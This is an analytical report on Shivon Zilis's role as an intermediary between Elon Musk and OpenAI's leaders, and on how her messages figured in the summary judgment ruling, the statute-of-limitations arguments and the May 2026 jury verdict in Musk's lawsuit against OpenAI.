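OpenAI's lawyers argued that Zilis was Musk's ally inside the organization and kept acting on his behalf after he left. Miller (2026), for MLex, writes that she spent hours on the stand disputing the claim that she was his informant. The opposing case is that she carried messages between people who all knew she was doing it. Both sides agree that information reached Musk through her, but they dispute whether OpenAI's leaders knew and accepted it.

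Brockman and Altman both knew who employed Zilis when they talked to her about the negotiations in 2017. The Ringer (2026) reproduces the email of September 21, 2017 in which Altman told Musk he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Zilis and Teller were openly copied in, which would be unusual if she were a covert source. She did hide things from OpenAI that year, such as Musk's funding freeze and his idea of filling the board with his own people. This counts against her as a neutral go-between, but it doesn't support the charge that she was secretly taking information out of OpenAI.

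The evidence for 2018 is more mixed. The February text was OpenAI's best exhibit, because in it she asked Musk alone whether to stay friendly and told him that Sutskever might be open to leaving. Nothing suggests that Altman or Brockman knew she had done either. Her long email that April better supports the view that she was a go-between, since Altman had given her the news and was about to speak to Musk himself.

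Altman's testimony on May 12 weakens the claim that Zilis was informing Musk covertly. He said he kept Musk informed of OpenAI's plans until Musk started a competing company, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. If so, Altman was willing for Musk to know much of what Zilis passed on. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, disputed that Altman had told Musk the full scope of his plans for outside investors. OpenAI was in the awkward position of arguing that Musk had been well informed while suggesting that Zilis had been underhand in informing him. Her testimony that she had briefed Musk was also awkward for his lawyers, who had called her as a witness and wanted to show that he had been kept in the dark.

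The claim that Zilis acted covertly for Musk while she was on OpenAI's board rests on inference, mainly from her closeness to him. She denied it under oath, and the one text that may contradict her is a defense of OpenAI.

### The words reporters chose

Most reporters described Zilis in neutral terms. Hinchliffe calls her a "go-between", Atkins an "intermediary" and Luciano-Adams a "trusted liaison". Miller and Luciano-Adams both correctly attribute the harsher description to OpenAI. Lopatto is the main exception. In her column, she gives her own opinion that Zilis's "primary allegiance was and is to Musk", based on a day in the courtroom and the exhibits shown there.

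Two of the news reports are imprecise about dates in ways that favor OpenAI's argument. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) says OpenAI's lawyers highlighted messages that appeared to show "then-board member" Zilis keeping Musk informed after he left. The updates to Musk that OpenAI relied on date from 2018, two years before she became a director. Gold writes that the evidence indicated Zilis was effectively a "conduit" until Musk started his own AI company in 2023. That is accurate if it means that Altman still went to her for advice about Musk, but the evidence that she passed news from OpenAI to Musk dates from 2017 and 2018.

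## How the court used her messages

The content and dates of Zilis's messages to Musk mattered more to his lawsuit than whether she was a director or an adviser when she wrote them. Musk said he had given OpenAI about $38 million on the condition that it stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. He said Altman and Brockman had broken both conditions and enriched themselves. OpenAI (2025) counted 26 causes of action in its October 2025 motion for summary judgment, which asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. The motion dealt with the four then heading for a first trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment.

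To prove fraud, Musk had to show that the founders had given him assurances they didn't mean, and that he had believed them. Zilis had passed some of these assurances on to him, so her messages could help him show that the founders had misled him. But he also had to sue in time, and Zilis had told him in 2018 that OpenAI planned to take investors' money. Her messages could therefore also help OpenAI show that he had known enough to sue years earlier.

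### Zilis as a plaintiff

Zilis was herself a plaintiff against OpenAI for about six months. She joined the case when Musk amended his complaint in November 2024, about twenty months after she left the nonprofit board. According to Fortune (2025), she and Musk accused OpenAI of self-dealing, meaning a transaction in which its own directors had a financial interest. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that claim in March 2025 because Zilis and Musk were no longer involved with OpenAI and therefore lacked standing to bring it.

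In the same ruling, the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but saying it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust.

Musk and Zilis had also asked California's Attorney General, who supervises charities, for relator status, which would have let them sue on the state's behalf. The Attorney General refused, and OpenAI told the court so on April 15 in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk's next complaint, filed on May 22, listed only him and his company X.AI Corp. as plaintiffs. There seems to be no public explanation for Zilis's exit, but the two refusals are a likely reason, because they blocked the most obvious ways for a former director to sue. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust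 Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, still lists her as a plaintiff at the end of the trial, which doesn't fit the May 2025 complaint.

Zilis, whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness in May 2026, had recently been a party on his side of the case. That is a further reason to discount what she said in his favor, and it gives more weight to her concession that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

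### OpenAI's argument that Musk sued too late

In its motion, filed on October 17, 2025, OpenAI argued that Musk's fraud theory rested on two communications from September 2017. One was Altman's email saying he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. The other was Zilis's account of what Brockman and Altman had told her, which OpenAI called "a second-hand report to Musk, filtered through Shivon Zilis". OpenAI said both were expressions of feeling, not statements of fact, and that Musk hadn't believed them anyway.

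On timing, OpenAI argued that the clock for a fraud claim starts when a plaintiff learns enough to make a reasonable person suspicious and look further. He needn't know that anyone has deceived him. OpenAI offered two starting dates:

- **September 2017**, because Musk had testified at his deposition that he was already suspicious then.
- **March 2019 at the latest**, because Altman had sent Musk a draft announcement of the for-profit subsidiary, and Musk had asked him to "be explicit" that he had no financial interest in it.

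Musk sued in August 2024, so a three-year limit would bar the fraud claims on either date. OpenAI argued that the unjust enrichment claim was also late. It attacked the charitable trust claim only on other grounds, though that claim failed at trial because it was late.

Zilis has almost no part in the timing argument in the version of the motion that OpenAI published. Long passages are blacked out, including much of the section on what Musk knew, and the visible text in that section relies on Musk's deposition and his dealings with Altman. Zilis appears only as an unreliable go-between for the assurances. Seven months later, OpenAI's lawyers showed jurors her notes and her updates to Musk.

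The apparent reversal is defensible because Zilis's messages were better evidence for OpenAI's purpose than for Musk's. An email from her to Musk is direct evidence of what Musk had heard, which is all OpenAI needed for its timing defense. Musk needed the messages to show what Brockman had said, and they show that only if Zilis reported him accurately.

### The order of January 15, 2026

In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers included statements relayed by Zilis among the assurances that could support a fraud claim. In her September 2017 email, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman wanted to carry on with the nonprofit, and she described Altman as "[g]reat with keeping non-profit". The judge cited these alongside Brockman's private notes of November 6, 2017. Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that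 if they became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie".

Brockman wrote those notes about six weeks after Zilis's email. The gap matters because a broken promise is fraud only if the speaker didn't intend to keep it when he made it, and Brockman may have been sincere in September and changed his mind by November. But the judge quoted a September note in which he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wondered what would take him to $1 billion. She also found that in January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. The January assurance is the most awkward for Brockman, because it came after the notes and didn't depend on Zilis's reporting.

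At this stage, the judge had to read the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk. She decided only that a jury could accept his reading of it, not that anyone had committed fraud.

Zilis's email also helped Musk on the statute of limitations, at least for 2017. OpenAI relied on his testimony that he had begun to suspect that year that he was being "swindled". Gonzalez Rogers answered that Altman and Brockman had reassured him after he voiced his doubts, and that he kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020. Musk may reasonably have stopped investigating after hearing, partly from his own employee, that he was not being tricked. The judge would not treat 2017 as the undisputed start of the limitations period.

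For 2018 and 2019, the judge considered Musk's own proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, the investors' terms and draft announcement that Altman sent him, and Microsoft's public investment of $1 billion. None of this came from Zilis. But elsewhere in the order, the judge wrote that "[t]hose close to Musk received intel on OpenAI's plans", citing five exhibits and naming nobody. Zilis is an obvious candidate, and so is Jared Birchall, to whom she forwarded the investors' terms.

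Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he couldn't have seen how far it had gone until 2023. The judge thought the two accounts conflicted enough to leave the question of timing for trial.

The judge's order is wrong about Zilis. It describes her in 2017 as "an OpenAI board member and Musk employee", and treats the assurance as something Brockman emailed to her. She was then an adviser, and the email was her own report to Musk. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* gets the sender and recipient right but calls her a "fellow board member", probably following the order. The error makes Musk's evidence look slightly stronger, because it suggests that one director was vouching to another for OpenAI's intentions, when Zilis could only repeat what the founders had told her.

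### The deadlines, and what Musk knew before them

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment under the statute of limitations, according to FindLaw. On the first claim, jurors had to consider whether he should have known before August 5, 2021 that OpenAI was spending resources outside its mission or launching a for-profit affiliate, according to *Elon Musk said Sam Altman 'stole' a non-profit* (2026). Counting back two years from the same filing date, August 5, 2024, puts the cutoff for the unjust enrichment claim at August 5, 2022.

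The table sets the main disclosures against those dates.

| Date | What there was to learn | How it reached Musk |
|---|---|---|
| March 25, 2018 | Large companies might invest for a return capped at 50 times their money | Zilis |
| April 23, 2018 | OpenAI would sell capped equity through an unusual subsidiary | Zilis, shortly before Altman was due to speak with him |
| August 31, 2018 | Terms for investors in the subsidiary | Altman |
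| March 6, 2019 | Draft announcement of the "capped-profit" company | Altman |
| July 2019 | Microsoft's $1 billion investment | Public announcement |
| September 2020 | Microsoft's exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model | Press reports |
| March 2021 | Microsoft's further $2 billion | Unknown; Zilis voted for the deal as a director |
| **August 5, 2021** | **Cut-off for the charitable trust claim** | |
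| **August 5, 2022** | **Cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim** | |
| Fall 2022 | Microsoft's planned $10 billion | Unclear; Musk cited only the press in his October complaint to Altman |

Zilis's reports on the subsidiary came more than three years before the earlier cut-off, so they count against Musk. But Altman also sent Musk the investors' terms about four months after her April email, and the draft announcement the following March, so a jury could have found the suit late even if Zilis had never written to Musk about the subsidiary.

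Musk's own words are stronger evidence than anything she sent. According to OpenAI's published timeline, he told its leaders in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", more than donations were ever likely to supply. On March 11, 2019, the day OpenAI announced the subsidiary, he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in "the for-profit arm". OpenAI presented this as his reply to the draft. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that he had ignored the draft and was responding five days later to press coverage. Either way, he knew that a for-profit arm existed. In September 2020, eleven months before the cut-off, he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

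This evidence also includes the "supportive in spirit" documents that OpenAI's lawyer showed Zilis at trial. Coverage of her testimony doesn't make clear whether the message in which Musk declined to invest went to her or to Altman. Musk did receive the terms he would have been considering directly from Altman, in an August 2018 email.

Musk's best reply was that he could know about a subsidiary without knowing what it had become. By the judge's account, OpenAI moved substantially all of its intellectual property and all of its employees into the for-profit company, and set the total profit cap above $250 billion. She saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the specifics of the cap. Zilis's March 2018 email had told him something about the cap, but it described a plan a year before the launch and stated the cap as a multiple for each investor, which doesn't show how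 large the total could grow. None of Zilis's published messages to Musk mentions the transfer of staff and technology.

Gonzalez Rogers also cited a 2018 remark by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. After Altman described plans for a commercial venture, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. Musk, one of those donors, knew at least that OpenAI was courting investors, because Zilis had told him. But the venture Altman described to Microsoft, which would sell AI hardware and services, was a different plan.

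She joined the nonprofit board before the first cut-off, August 2021, and left after the second, August 2022. The only Microsoft deal she approved before August 2021 was the March 2021 investment. Proof that she told Musk about it then would have helped OpenAI, but none has appeared. Anything she told him after August 2022 could not support the timing defense, because he would still have been within both time limits. OpenAI could therefore win without showing that she had leaked anything as a director.

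### The verdict

The nine jurors unanimously found for OpenAI on May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours. As Chakraborty describes, they answered two questions on the verdict form, finding that the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims were both filed too late, and skipped the rest as the form instructed. The form had no question about fraud, the claim for which Zilis's report of the assurances had mattered most.

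The jury was asked about what Musk should have known as well as what he did know, and the cutoff date was August 5, 2021. FindLaw therefore overstates the finding when it writes that the jury concluded Musk was aware before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. Jurors could have answered yes based on press reports and Altman's emails alone. When *Elon Musk said Sam Altman 'stole' a non-profit* was published, no juror had explained the decision, so nobody outside the jury could say whether Zilis's messages influenced it.

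The jurors skipped OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands", the rule that a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter can't ask a court for an equitable remedy. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports OpenAI's allegation that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival. Zilis's messages about recruiting bore more directly on this defense than on any other part of the case, so deciding it might have meant judging her conduct. The verdict contains no finding that she was Musk's informant or that she breached a duty to OpenAI. She was not a defendant, and nobody asked the jurors to decide either point.

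The verdict took effect because the judge adopted it. The Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reported that, shortly before the trial, she had limited the jury to an advisory role. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quoted her as saying, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," and she dismissed both claims as untimely the same day. Law360 expected a written ruling to follow. Any findings about Zilis would most likely appear in it, but no such ruling seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

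Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The judge suggested that he might have difficulty on appeal, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. *Elon Musk said Sam Altman 'stole' a non-profit* argues that the deadline matters because people spend money and make decisions believing their actions are allowed, and unwinding those decisions after a late suit can cost more than the suit would justly repay.

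Eight days after the verdict, Swift (2026) wrote in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims. No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December.
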